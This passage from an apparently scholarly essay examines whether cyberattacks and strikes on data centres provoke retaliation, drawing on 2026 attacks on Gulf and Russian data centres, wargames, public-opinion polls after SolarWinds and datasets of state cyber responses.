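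The drone strikes on AWS data centres in the UAE are a probable but unconfirmed example of attacks without casualties. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reported that AWS said it was prioritizing employee safety but did not disclose whether any staff were injured.

Iran gave more than one justification for the attacks. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that claimed responsibility, said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas, which would make the data centers military targets. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, reports that Tehran also described its attacks on data centers and US business interests as retaliation for American attacks on civilian installations in Iran.

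In July, the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Iran said it was responding to recent US attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin (Williams, *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, 2026). A memorandum of understanding had largely ended active hostilities in June.

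The American response is hard to connect to the data centers. The United States was already fighting Iran when the March strikes took place. It launched new attacks on the night of July 20, about when Iran claimed to have hit Bahrain, but the stated aim of the American attacks was to reduce Iran's ability to attack merchant ships. The data center may still have played a part in the decision, but the US government did not present it as the main reason.

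The best-documented responses in the Gulf are defensive. The UAE is considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, it is also reportedly reviewing plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. Governments might take these steps because there was little demand for retaliation, or because they wanted to retaliate but judged it too dangerous.

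The largest gap in the evidence is public opinion. To measure demand for retaliation, a poll would have to ask Americans, Emiratis or Bahrainis what they wanted done about the attacks on Amazon's data centers. Polls on the war as a whole would not measure this, because people could support or oppose the war for reasons unrelated to those attacks.

Data centers in the Gulf remain possible targets. In March, the IRGC named 17 US companies and the Emirati AI company G42 as potential targets. In October, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that data centers and AI facilities across the region could be attacked if the war resumed.

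### Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centers

In the autumn of 2026, Russia struck data centers in Ukraine, disrupting the internet and television broadcasts. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) describes how Ukraine then hit five data centers in Russia within eleven days. Between October 8 and 11, its drones struck three owned by the Russian technology company Yandex, including one that housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Ukraine hit a data center and AI hub for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on October 14 and a data center serving the social network VKontakte on October 18.

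The damage interrupted banking, online shopping and ride-hailing for ordinary Russians, and reportedly forced some courts to postpone sessions. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the affected facilities at about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. Yandex said in November that it had permanently lost 3 percent of the affected cloud customer data.

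On October 19, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at the telecommunications company Datagroup's data center, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Ukrainian drones also hit a Russian finance ministry data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*.

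The Council on Foreign Relations describes Ukraine's strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Fortune says only that they "closely followed" the Russian attacks. If they were retaliation, Ukraine responded to physical attacks on computers with the same kind of attack and showed none of the restraint that Lin-Greenberg's drone teams did, which would fit the means-based view.

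The caution is justified because both countries were already attacking each other's infrastructure. Russia had bombed Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine had hit Russian oil refineries and the warehouses of online retailers. Ukraine might have struck Yandex in October even if Russia had never attacked a Ukrainian data center, because the company was valuable to Russia and its facilities were hard to defend.

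### Why a war hides the answer

To learn how much an attack on a data center raises demand for retaliation, researchers need to know what people would have wanted without the attack, which is hard to find out in the middle of a war. Many Americans who favored bombing Iran after March 1 probably favored it the day before, and their government was already doing it. A poll could show very high support for airstrikes even if the attacks on data centers had not increased it.

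Other attacks make the problem worse, because anger about deaths in an air campaign can spread to everything the enemy does. Someone who wants revenge after a week with both a deadly missile attack and a ruined data center may not know how much each contributed. Pollsters who happened to be conducting a survey on March 1 could in principle compare people interviewed just before and just after the strikes, but the war was so new that opinion was probably changing quickly for other reasons.

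War also removes most doubt about who the attacker is. Iran claimed the strikes on Amazon, and few people in Russia would have wondered who sent drones to Yandex. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how the public would react if a data center burned down in peacetime and investigators needed months to identify a culprit.

It is unclear which public to study in the Gulf case, because the buildings were in the UAE and Bahrain but their owner was American. Emiratis and Bahrainis experienced the attack on their territory and many of the outages, while Americans might have seen it as an attack on an American company or as a distant foreign event. An attack on a data center in Virginia would not have this ambiguity.

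The direction of the bias is also uncertain. A country at war may treat a wrecked data center as a minor loss, whereas the same strike in peacetime could look like the start of a war and provoke far more anger. Or war may make people more willing to strike back after any attack, when in peacetime they would accept sanctions. The 2019 shootdown is more informative here because the United States and Iran were not openly at war, but it involved a military drone and one president's decision.

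A survey experiment could avoid these problems by setting the attack in peacetime. The experiments proposed earlier could add a version, modeled on Lin-Greenberg's rescued pilot, in which people were working in the building and all escaped. If respondents wanted much more retaliation for that attack than for one on an empty building, the danger to life would matter even without deaths. The malware version would also need to distinguish occupied from empty buildings, because hackers who start a fire in an occupied building also endanger lives.

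## Whether officials in wargames hold back after cyberattacks

Officials decide whether a country retaliates, and they may judge a cyberattack differently than the public does. Serious cyberattacks during an international crisis are rare, and governments keep their deliberations about them secret, so researchers study officials' reactions mostly through wargames.

Players in these games respond mildly when a cyberattack hits their own side, and they also choose cyberattacks as a mild response to other events, such as an invasion. People often confuse these two findings, but only the first shows how much retaliation a cyberattack provokes. A government could do either without the other. It might ignore hacks against it but think that hacking other countries is too dangerous, or it might hack freely but respond to a hack with missiles.

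### Six games at the Naval War College

The clearest evidence that officials hold back comes from crisis games that the US Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016. Schneider compared six of them in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*. The players were 150 to 200 US government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players varied between games, and the cyber tools became more complex over the years, as they did in real life.

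No American team retaliated for a cyberattack in any of the six games, although the worst of the attacks had what Schneider calls "nuclear effects" in allied countries. One player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

The organizers told players who the attacker was, so doubt about the attacker's identity cannot explain the players' restraint. This is evidence against the strictest form of the covertness view.

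However, six games is a small sample. Even if teams retaliated in 40 percent of such games, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no retaliation in six. The scenarios also turned into armed conflicts. A team that is already bombing an adversary may see no need to respond separately to its hacking, so some of the apparent restraint could come from teams focusing on the armed conflict.

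Players were also reluctant to launch cyberattacks. In five of the six games, they did so only after destructive attacks with conventional weapons. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to hack the adversary, and they repeatedly said that cyberattacks could escalate the conflict, even to nuclear war.

In the remaining game, the leader of the American team launched early cyberattacks on domestic and military targets, followed by a large conventional offensive. Schneider concludes that a leader's personality and appetite for risk strongly influence how a country uses cyber operations. Average behavior across games may therefore be a poor predictor of what one president would do.

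The games could not establish why players held back. Schneider suggests that they may have avoided launching cyberattacks because the United States is unusually vulnerable to them and can rely on its superior conventional forces instead. Schneider also suggests that players may have extended the nuclear taboo to cyber weapons, partly because US Strategic Command, which controls nuclear forces, had also overseen cyber operations.

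She offers two explanations for why players did not respond to cyberattacks. A country as powerful as the United States may feel able to absorb them, or a virtual and unfamiliar threat may not provoke the instinctive reaction that a physical one does. Officials in weaker countries might retaliate if the reason is American power, but they should also hold back if it is human psychology.

### The crisis between Green and Purple

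Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano studied both kinds of restraint in one experiment. They invented a crisis between Green and Purple, two nuclear-armed rivals with a territorial dispute. They varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident by the rival and whether players could respond with cyber options.

The 400 players in their tabletop exercise included 213 students in advanced politics courses, 100 members of the military and 40 government officials who worked on foreign policy. About three quarters were American. Each player received one of four versions of the briefing packet, said what kind of response they wanted, and then recommended three specific actions. Each version went to 100 players, so the numbers below are also percentages. In most versions, a few players were undecided.

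| Version of the crisis | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber incident, cyber options** | 41 | 51 | 5 |
| **Cyber incident, no cyber options** | 44 | 46 | 3 |
| **No cyber incident, cyber options** | 57 | 35 | 7 |
| **No cyber incident, no cyber options** | 28 | 67 | 5 |

Only 20 of the 400 players wanted to escalate. Overall, the same number wanted to calm the crisis with a cyber incident as without one (85 of 200 in each case). Players therefore did not treat hacking as a special provocation. But the experiment did not compare a cyberattack with a bombing that did the same damage, so it cannot show that players would have responded more forcefully to the bombing.

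Having cyber options seems to have made players less inclined to escalate. Of the 200 players who had them, 98 wanted to de-escalate, compared with 72 of the 200 who did not. Fewer players with cyber options also chose a set of actions that the researchers scored as more escalatory than average (59, compared with 89).

Players used cyber tools in 52 percent of their escalatory choices when there was no sign of hacking by the rival, but in only 17 percent when there was. The researchers think players expected a rival active in cyberspace to be better at blunting a cyberattack. When players replaced a military action, they most often compromised the personal data of individual soldiers instead of staging a public show of force with ships and aircraft.

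Jensen and Valeriano presented the same crisis scenario to about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel (*What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?*, Atlantic Council, 2019). Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 42 percent of those without cyber options chose a show of military force, compared with 27 percent of those who had them.

Many of the "cyber options" that respondents chose were mild defensive measures rather than cyberattacks, however. Across the three countries, 651 people who were offered cyber options wanted a proportional response. Of these, 363 chose to strengthen their country's cyber defenses, while only 54 chose to deface the rival's websites. Among those who wanted to de-escalate, the most popular cyber option was working with industry to protect networks. The survey is therefore better evidence that people like having defensive options than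 that they see hacking as a substitute for bombing.

Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, argues that their research cannot support this. Participants said whether they wanted to de-escalate before they saw any options, and the researchers had decided in advance which options counted as de-escalatory. Participants who already wanted to de-escalate then tended to choose the options with that label. Jensen and Valeriano acknowledge that they did not test whether the rival would also see those options as de-escalatory.

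The order of the questions also makes the tabletop results harder to explain. If players stated their preference before seeing their options, having cyber options should not have affected it. Yet in the versions without a cyber incident, 57 players with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28 without them, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The packets may have mentioned Green's cyber capabilities earlier, or players in the same session may have influenced one another. Until someone works out which explanation is right, the evidence for the apparent calming effect is weak.

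### What 580 players did with a cyber weapon

Schneider and colleagues ran a game with 580 players in which the target was the systems that governments use to command their nuclear weapons. Teams of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". Its equally powerful neighbor, "Other State", had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In a second scenario, Other State invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

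The researchers randomly assigned the 115 teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had an "exploit", a cyber tool with a high probability of cutting off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Teams in the second had a "vulnerability", meaning that Other State had such a tool to use against them. The third group had both, and the fourth had neither. The descriptions left it unclear how long the exploit would last and how a team could fix the vulnerability.

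No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons in either scenario. Many scholars had expected the vulnerability to be dangerous, because a government that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them while it still can. But among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work, which made a nuclear confrontation look like a bad idea.

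The vulnerability also led some teams to give lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the decision, so that they could still retaliate. Both steps raise the risk of an accidental nuclear launch. One team ordered its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State about the order. This policy showed very little restraint toward cyberattacks, although the team never had to carry it out.

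Having the exploit encouraged aggression. In the first scenario, 45 percent of the teams with the exploit but no vulnerability used it. Teams with both used it only about half as often, apparently because some feared a similar attack. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only the exploit and 92 percent of the teams with both used it, so the deterrent effect was gone. The exploit was so attractive that about 30 percent of the teams without it included it in their plans anyway.

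Many players called the exploit a "less escalatory option" because it seemed less visible than an airstrike and harder to trace. But their most common reason for using it was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included the exploit. Nineteen of those 39 combined it with attacks by other means.

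Only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and only in the second scenario. Among teams with an exploit, 21 percent of those without a vulnerability and 11 percent of those with one did so. A typical group had fewer than 30 teams, so these percentages represent only about nine teams in total. Still, the most aggressive plans in the game came from teams that had a tool players regarded as mild.

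Players may also have been wrong to believe the exploit was mild. The teams had no live opponent, and no umpire decided what happened next. A real Other State that suddenly could not launch its missiles might have assumed an attack was minutes away.

The game does not show how players respond when a cyberattack hits them, because teams learned of a vulnerability (a weakness that an enemy could use) before any attack happened. It therefore provides good evidence about the temptation to use cyber weapons but almost none about demand for retaliation. The Hoover Institution lists another paper from the same series, *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle, but not a Lot of Bang* (2022), which also concerns how players use cyber operations.

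### Holding back from hacking and holding back after a hack

The three sets of games agree less than summaries of them suggest:

| Games | After a cyberattack on their own side | When considering cyberattacks on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Naval War College** | No retaliation | Reluctant, for fear of escalation |
| **Jensen and Valeriano** | A cyber incident made no overall difference | Often preferred defensive cyber measures |
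| **Schneider and colleagues** | Not tested | Eager, partly because it seemed less escalatory |

Restraint in launching cyber operations is easily confused with restraint in responding to them, as Fischerkeller's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* shows. He cites the Naval War College games as evidence that officials see cyber operations as escalatory, and quotes a player who said that cyber is "different psychologically" to explain why players did not launch them. In Schneider's account, that remark follows her finding that no team retaliated for cyberattacks. Fischerkeller does not mention this finding, even though it suggests that cyberattacks are less provocative than players feared.

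The officials at the Naval War College seem to have been inconsistent. They worried that hacking an adversary could lead to nuclear war, but did not retaliate when an adversary hacked them. They may have expected foreign leaders to be more excitable than they were, or thought that only a country as strong as the United States could afford to ignore an attack. If officials elsewhere also expect Americans to be more excitable than themselves, fear of retaliation could deter them from cyberattacks. But Americans would be unlikely to retaliate, so the deterrence would last only until someone attacked.

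Schneider's suggestion about American military superiority may explain why the later players hacked so readily when the earlier ones would not. In the game with 580 players, the two states were equally strong, so a team could not count on winning with conventional forces and had more reason to use the exploit. The researchers had also told teams that the exploit would probably work. And the later players may have been less cautious than senior officials, since only 27 percent of them had government experience.

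### Are officials more restrained than the public?

In Kreps and Schneider's survey, 42 percent of Americans supported airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed thousands. None of the teams in the Naval War College wargames retaliated, even for very destructive cyberattacks. This looks like a large difference between officials and the public, but part of it could be because the officials decided in teams while survey respondents answered individually.

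Suppose that teams of five people vote on whether to launch airstrikes, and that each member is as likely to vote yes as a respondent in Kreps and Schneider's survey. A majority would favor airstrikes in 35 percent of teams after the cyberattack, which 42 percent of individuals would answer with airstrikes, and in 59 percent of teams after the conventional attack, for which the individual figure is 55 percent. Voting in teams would therefore widen the gap between the two attacks from 13 percentage points to 24 without changing anyone's opinion.

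The calculation shows that officials could hold much the same views as the public and still retaliate less often after a cyberattack. The same could happen in a real government, since leaders usually consult a group before deciding, although cabinets don't decide by simple majority and advisers influence one another.

Jensen and Valeriano's work allows a closer comparison because the public and the players faced the same crisis and answered individually. About 10 percent of the public wanted to escalate, both in the United States and across the three countries, compared with 5 percent of the players. Education or an interest in foreign policy could explain the players' greater caution just as well as experience in office could, since more than half of them were students and only a tenth were government officials.

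The cyber incident made as little difference to the public as to the players. In the three countries combined, 10.5 percent of the public wanted to escalate when the crisis involved a cyber incident and 10.3 percent when it did not. This evidence suggests that officials and the public react similarly to cyber incidents, though they may differ in how willing they are to escalate.

### Calm in peacetime, dangerous in a crisis

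In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis offer a way to reconcile the optimists and the pessimists. They think cyber operations tend to calm conflicts during relative peace but can inflame them in an acute crisis.

They argue that hacking works as a pressure-release valve in peacetime. A leader who feels compelled to act can order a cyberattack that kills no one, and the target can respond mildly or not at all. One of their examples is President Trump's choice of a cyberattack over airstrikes on Iran in 2019. This is negative feedback, in which a push toward conflict sets off pressures against it.

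Healey and Jervis expect this to last only if the next few decades resemble the past few, which they doubt. They think states are taking bigger risks in cyberspace. Foreign hackers who broke into the Obama and McCain presidential campaigns in 2008 only gathered intelligence, but in 2016 Russia released stolen emails to influence the election. Such competition could itself cause a crisis, and they think severe crises are also becoming more likely for other reasons. Once a crisis begins, there are more opportunities for provocation, mistakes and misperception. Cyber conflict could then provoke more cyber conflict and leave leaders with fewer choices.

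The wargames support part of this argument. When the crisis in the game with 580 players became more intense, teams used the exploit far more often, and fear of a similar attack stopped deterring them. This is the kind of reversal that Healey and Jervis describe, but it concerns the use of cyber weapons, not retaliation for cyberattacks. The Naval War College teams did not retaliate for cyberattacks even after crises had turned into armed conflict, when such attacks should have been most provocative. In Jensen and Valeriano's game, which simulated a crisis between nuclear powers, a cyber incident did not make players more willing to escalate.

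Fischerkeller, who works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, is more pessimistic. He points out in an Atlantic Council essay that no one has any experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. He thinks existing research gives no reason to be confident that cyber operations would calm such a crisis or even avoid making it worse.

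His reasons concern the conditions of a crisis, when the stakes are high, war is a real possibility, and leaders feel they have little time. States have few shared rules about which cyber operations are acceptable in those conditions, so one side may take a step it considers harmless but the other sees as an attack. The effects are also hard to predict. Malware aimed at a small local power grid could spread to a much larger one, and an adversary that might accept this as an accident in calm times would probably be suspicious in a crisis.

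Fischerkeller objects even to cyberattacks whose effects the attacker can undo, which some strategists favor as a safe way to apply pressure. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a side gains the advantage in a crisis by leaving its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. An attacker who can easily undo an attack's effects may seem to be looking for a way out, and so encourage the opponent to push harder.

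These arguments are plausible, but they rest mainly on theory. The game with 580 players, published two years later, placed teams in a military crisis with an equal nuclear power. Its results support his caution about using cyber weapons, since teams with an exploit made the most aggressive plans. But the game did not test whether a cyberattack would provoke its target, because no one played the target.

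Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that whether officials hold back also depends on how the victim has built its networks. If a country runs its nuclear forces through a few central hubs, a successful attack on one could do great damage, which creates incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. If the same networks serve nuclear and conventional forces, a state fighting a conventional war could accidentally hit a nuclear system, and its opponent might think a nuclear attack was coming. She considers attacks that undermine officials' trust in their data the most dangerous, because they degrade officials' decisions.

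This helps explain why evidence about one kind of cyberattack may not apply to another. Officials who ignore the loss of a financial network might react differently to losing their early warning of a missile attack, even if neither loss killed anyone. The finding that vulnerability produces restraint may also not hold between unequal states, since it came from a game between equals. Schneider describes the argument that it might take little for a weaker state such as North Korea to use its nuclear weapons first if it feared losing control of them. A 2022 North Korean law threatens preemptive nuclear use if a fatal attack on important strategic targets seems imminent.

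Schneider told Texas National Security Review that she had expected uncertainty about cyberattacks to be the main path to war, but in her games it made players confused and anxious, and slowed them down. She now worries more about confidence, because a state that believes it can blind its enemy by attacking a few data centers may be more tempted to strike first than one whose enemy has spread its data widely.

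### Few games, no real stakes and mostly American players

The finding that officials do not retaliate rests on the six games at the Naval War College, and such a small number is a serious limitation. The later game had 115 teams, but it does not make up for this because they faced a different question. Jensen and David Banks ran another eight games about a crisis between the United States and China, in which players chose actions from cards and an umpire rolled a die to decide whether each action succeeded. According to Fischerkeller, both sides were less aggressive than expected, including in their use of cyberattacks, but the design could not show why.

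Critics can also object that nothing real is at stake in a wargame. Defenders reply that games are more absorbing than surveys because players spend hours on a detailed scenario and have to persuade one another. Schelling recalled that participants in the games he knew began to treat the crisis as one that could be real. One player in the 580-person game reported being "overruled and impeached" by their team for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

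Players in wargames do not always hold back. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams that lost an aircrew in the game recommended military strikes, although they knew that no one had really died. A lack of real stakes therefore cannot fully explain why players hold back after cyberattacks. It could explain part of their restraint if an imaginary hack is harder to take seriously than an imaginary missile. Games also leave out angry voters and news coverage, which could push a real government toward retaliation.

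The players were mostly Western. The Naval War College players came from the US government, and 71 percent of the players in the 580-person game were American, although it included sessions in Thailand and Argentina. Americans may hold back because their country is powerful, so the results may not apply to players from weaker countries.

The survey of Russians and Israelis is somewhat reassuring because it found no sign that a cyber incident provokes Russians more than Americans. Russians were more willing to escalate than Americans, and Israelis were less willing. But in Russia, 16.2 percent wanted to escalate when there was a cyber incident and 15.4 percent when there was not, and in Israel the figures were 5.6 and 5.4 percent. Both differences are well within the margin of error. The survey did not include Russian officials, whose views could be different.

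### A game that could settle the question

A better game would adapt the survey design proposed earlier by randomly assigning teams to suffer either a cyberattack or an otherwise identical physical attack. None of the games described here made that comparison. The attack should come before any fighting starts. Otherwise, a team might not respond simply because it is busy with a war.

Each team should also face a live opponent, so that the researchers could record what the attacking team meant by a cyberattack and how the defending team understood it. That would test the claim that hacking is a mild response, which so far rests on the attackers' opinions.

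If 60 percent of teams used force after the physical attack and 30 percent did after the cyberattack, researchers would need roughly 42 defending teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible, since Schneider and colleagues recruited 115 teams. Testing whether the difference disappears in an acute crisis would take about four times as many teams. The players should include serving officials from several countries, including countries much weaker than their opponent. A sample of the public should also answer individually about the same attacks.

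The game could also vary the damage to look for a threshold. According to War on the Rocks, the Naval War College ran a game with private companies in 2017 to study when cyberattacks on American infrastructure become a national security incident. Adding matched physical attacks to such a game would show whether officials set a different threshold for malware than for bombs.

If teams retaliated less for the cyberattack in both the mild and the acute crisis, the restraint at the Naval War College would look like a general reaction to hacking. If they held back only in the mild crisis, Healey and Jervis would be right, and peacetime surveys would understate the demand for retaliation in a crisis. If only American teams held back, the most likely explanation would be that powerful countries can hold back at little risk.

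## Whether survey answers predict what governments do

Survey respondents and wargame players make choices that have no consequences. Polls taken after real cyberattacks, and records of how governments responded, offer a partial check on whether those choices resemble what governments do.

### Why leaders might listen to the public

Kreps and Das give four reasons to expect public opinion to matter after a cyberattack. Elected leaders have political incentives to heed voters' views on the use of force. Investigators usually need time to identify the attacker, which gives leaders time to gauge public opinion, even without polls. The government has no settled protocol for responding, and officials who disagree may choose whatever is popular. The public also cares about the subject. In a poll that Kreps and Das cite, 94 percent called cyberattacks a serious threat.

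These are reasons to expect public opinion to influence policy, but they don't show that it does. A slow investigation gives leaders time to shape public opinion as well as read it. If politicians choose a response first and then persuade voters to support it, polls will match policy even though public opinion didn't influence it.

Leaders and voters may also reach the same view independently. Kreps and Das reported in Good Authority that some of their respondents opposed retaliation because they feared "World War III". A president could decide not to bomb Russia for the same reason, without being influenced by public opinion.

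### Two polls after the SolarWinds hack

The SolarWinds hack is a useful case because pollsters asked Americans about it before their government responded. The hack began in March 2020 and became public that December. Politicians from both parties soon called for retaliation, though President Trump played the hack down. Insurance Journal's *Suspected Russian Hack of U.S. Government* (2020) quotes Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, calling the hack "virtually a declaration of war", and Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, demanding retaliation "and not just with sanctions". Durbin wanted to "respond in kind" but said he was not calling for all-out war, according to Air Force Times' *No. 2 Senate Democrat Russia hack a virtual invasion* (2020).

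In the survey reported in The National Interest, Leah Matchett, Lauren Sukin and Kathryn Hedgecock asked 2,500 Americans which response they most preferred. They ran it over about a week, between mid-December 2020 and Joe Biden's inauguration on January 20, 2021. Because only 42 percent chose offensive retaliation, they concluded that the public was "highly skeptical" of retaliating.

The breakdown by sex suggests more support for an offensive response than the overall figure of 42 percent. Among men, 25 percent preferred a physical attack on Russia and 34 percent a cyberattack. Among women, the figures were 13 and 27 percent. In a sample split evenly between men and women, about half would therefore have preferred an offensive response. The overall figure would be 42 percent only if about nine in ten respondents were women. Whatever the cause of the mismatch, it is safer to say that Americans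 were divided over offensive retaliation than that most opposed it.

A second survey asked about each response separately, so people could support several. Smeltz and Helm, in *SolarWinds Hack*, report the answers of 1,021 adults interviewed for the Chicago Council from January 29 to February 1, 2021. In July 2021, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about similar responses to cyberattacks in general:

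| Response | To the SolarWinds hack | To cyberattacks in general |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | At least 70% in every party group | 85% |
| **Cyberattack on government computers** | 48% of Democrats, 46% of Republicans | 59% |
| **Airstrikes on military targets** | No more than 12% in any party group | 41% |

Support for airstrikes was more than three times as high when the question named no particular attack as when it named SolarWinds, so answers to the general question greatly overstated how many Americans wanted airstrikes after that hack. SolarWinds was an act of espionage that destroyed nothing, and people asked about "cyberattacks" may have pictured something worse, or a weaker enemy than Russia.

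Among people who had followed the SolarWinds story most closely, 60 percent supported hacking the Russian government's computers, but only 13 percent supported airstrikes. These people may already have been more willing than others to retaliate before they heard any news. If the coverage did change their minds, it increased their support for hacking but not for airstrikes.

### What the United States did about SolarWinds

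The government responded on April 15, 2021, about four months after the hack became public. It formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said it had high confidence in that conclusion. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) lists sanctions on six Russian technology companies, the expulsion of ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission, and a ban on American financial institutions buying new government bonds directly from Russia. The same package also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election and occupying Crimea, so it is hard to tell how much was retaliation for the hack.

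Sanctions were also the most popular response in the Chicago Council survey. But President Biden gave his own reasons for restraint, saying that he could have gone further but "chose to be proportionate", and that he did not want a cycle of escalation (The Washington Times, 2021).

Experts interviewed for the Atlantic Council's *The 5×5—How retaliation shapes cyber conflict* (2021) disagreed about what drove the decision to impose sanctions. Simon Handler thought publicity and political pressure contributed "in no small part." The pressure he describes came from members of Congress, some of whom wanted more than sanctions. Jenny Jun gave a reason for restraint that does not depend on voters. She said the United States carries out similar espionage, so a harsh response would give other countries a justification for punishing it.

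The United States may also have responded in secret. Gil Baram, another of the experts, noted that officials had suggested further "unseen" measures might follow. If those measures included hacking Russia, the government did what almost half the public supported. But public demand would be an unlikely motive, because voters cannot give a president credit for an operation they never hear about.

Biden's response to SolarWinds is weak evidence that public opinion influences policy, because he would probably have chosen something similar for strategic reasons alone. A case in which most voters wanted airstrikes and the president's advisers opposed them would be more informative. Researchers could also create such a disagreement in a wargame by giving teams of officials the same crisis with different poll results.

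### How rival states have responded since 2000

Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, used a dataset that they maintain with Ryan Maness. It covers 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They report that 89 of these operations, or 33 percent, drew a cyber response within a year. The appendix, which counts 88, allows a comparison by type of operation:

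| Type of operation | Number | Share that drew a cyber response |
|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | 148 | 28% |
| **Disruption, such as defacing websites** | 89 | 34% |
| **Degradation, which damages or destroys networks or their functions** | 35 | 49% |

A gap as large as the one between espionage and degradation would occur by chance only about 2 times in 100. Governments seem to respond more often when a cyberattack does more harm, as the effects-based view predicts. However, degradation is also easier to notice than spying, so some of the gap may come from victims who were slow to discover the spying.

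Valeriano and Jensen say that responses are rarely more severe than the original attack, but in their appendix, 30 of the 88 responses were more severe, 39 were as severe and 19 were milder. Twenty of the 30 more severe responses were to attacks with one of the two lowest severity scores, so a response could be more severe than the attack and still be mild. No response scored above 6 on the ten-point scale, on which scores of 7 or more imply sustained national damage and death.

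The dataset counts only cyber operations as responses, so it cannot show how often governments used military force. The best source on that is a historical review by Healey and Jervis, *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. They found that, as of 2020, no state had responded to another state's cyberattack with physical force, but they acknowledge that some responses may have been covert. *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), a book chapter on American rivalries with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, likewise found nothing that could reasonably count as escalation.

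How often governments appear to respond to cyberattacks depends on which incidents researchers include. A later version of the dataset, described in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, has 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020 but excludes those by criminals and other nonstate attackers. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416 from 2000 to 2024. A broader count would probably lower the response rate by including more minor incidents that drew no response. The rate would be higher if researchers could see secret retaliation.

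Public demand is unlikely to explain many of the stronger responses. Valeriano and Jensen classify 35 responses as more than low-level, and link 25 of them to American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers. Most voters would have known nothing about these operations, in which the United States waited inside its adversaries' networks, gathered intelligence and then struck at specific threats.

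### Israel's airstrike on Hamas hackers

On May 4, 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that housed Hamas cyber operatives, according to CCDCOE's *Israeli attack against Hamas cyber headquarters in Gaza (2019)*. This is the best-known physical response to a cyberattack. Calcalist's *Israel Bombed Hamas Building to Thwart Cyber Attack* (2019) reported that the Israeli military said it had stopped the cyberattack by technical means before striking the building. The military also gave a warning, so the building was empty, according to Healey and Jervis.

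Israel and Hamas were already fighting when Israel carried out the strike. Liptak (2019) reported that Hamas had fired more than 600 rockets into Israel, and that at least 27 Palestinians and four Israeli civilians had died. The Hudson Institute's *Hamas Cyber Attack and Israel's Armed Response* describes the strike as part of a larger operation against the rocket fire. Israel was bombing hundreds of other targets that weekend, so one more strike carried little risk of starting a war. Valeriano (2020), in *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, considers the strike de-escalatory compared with alternatives such as a ground operation.

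Public demand cannot easily explain the strike. The military announced the attempted cyberattack and the airstrike in the same message, which began "cleared for release", so Israelis apparently learned about the attempt only after their government had responded to it. If they were demanding force that weekend, it was much more likely because of the rockets.

The Israeli military publicized the strike within hours, with a press release, pictures, video and a mocking tweet, according to The Strategist's *HamasCyberHQ.exe has been removed* (2019). It may have expected Israelis to approve, or wanted to frighten other hackers. In May 2021, again during open fighting, Israel bombed two more Hamas cyber sites (Cimpanu, *Israel bombed two Hamas cyber targets*).

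### Albania's break with Iran

Albania's response to a cyberattack in 2022 was unusually strong for a country at peace, though it did not involve force. The attack hit government systems on July 15. On September 7, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, cut diplomatic relations and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Iran denied involvement. According to The Iran Primer, no country had cut diplomatic relations over a cyberattack before. The Modern War Institute notes that Albania, a NATO member, also considered invoking Article 5, the alliance's promise of collective defense.

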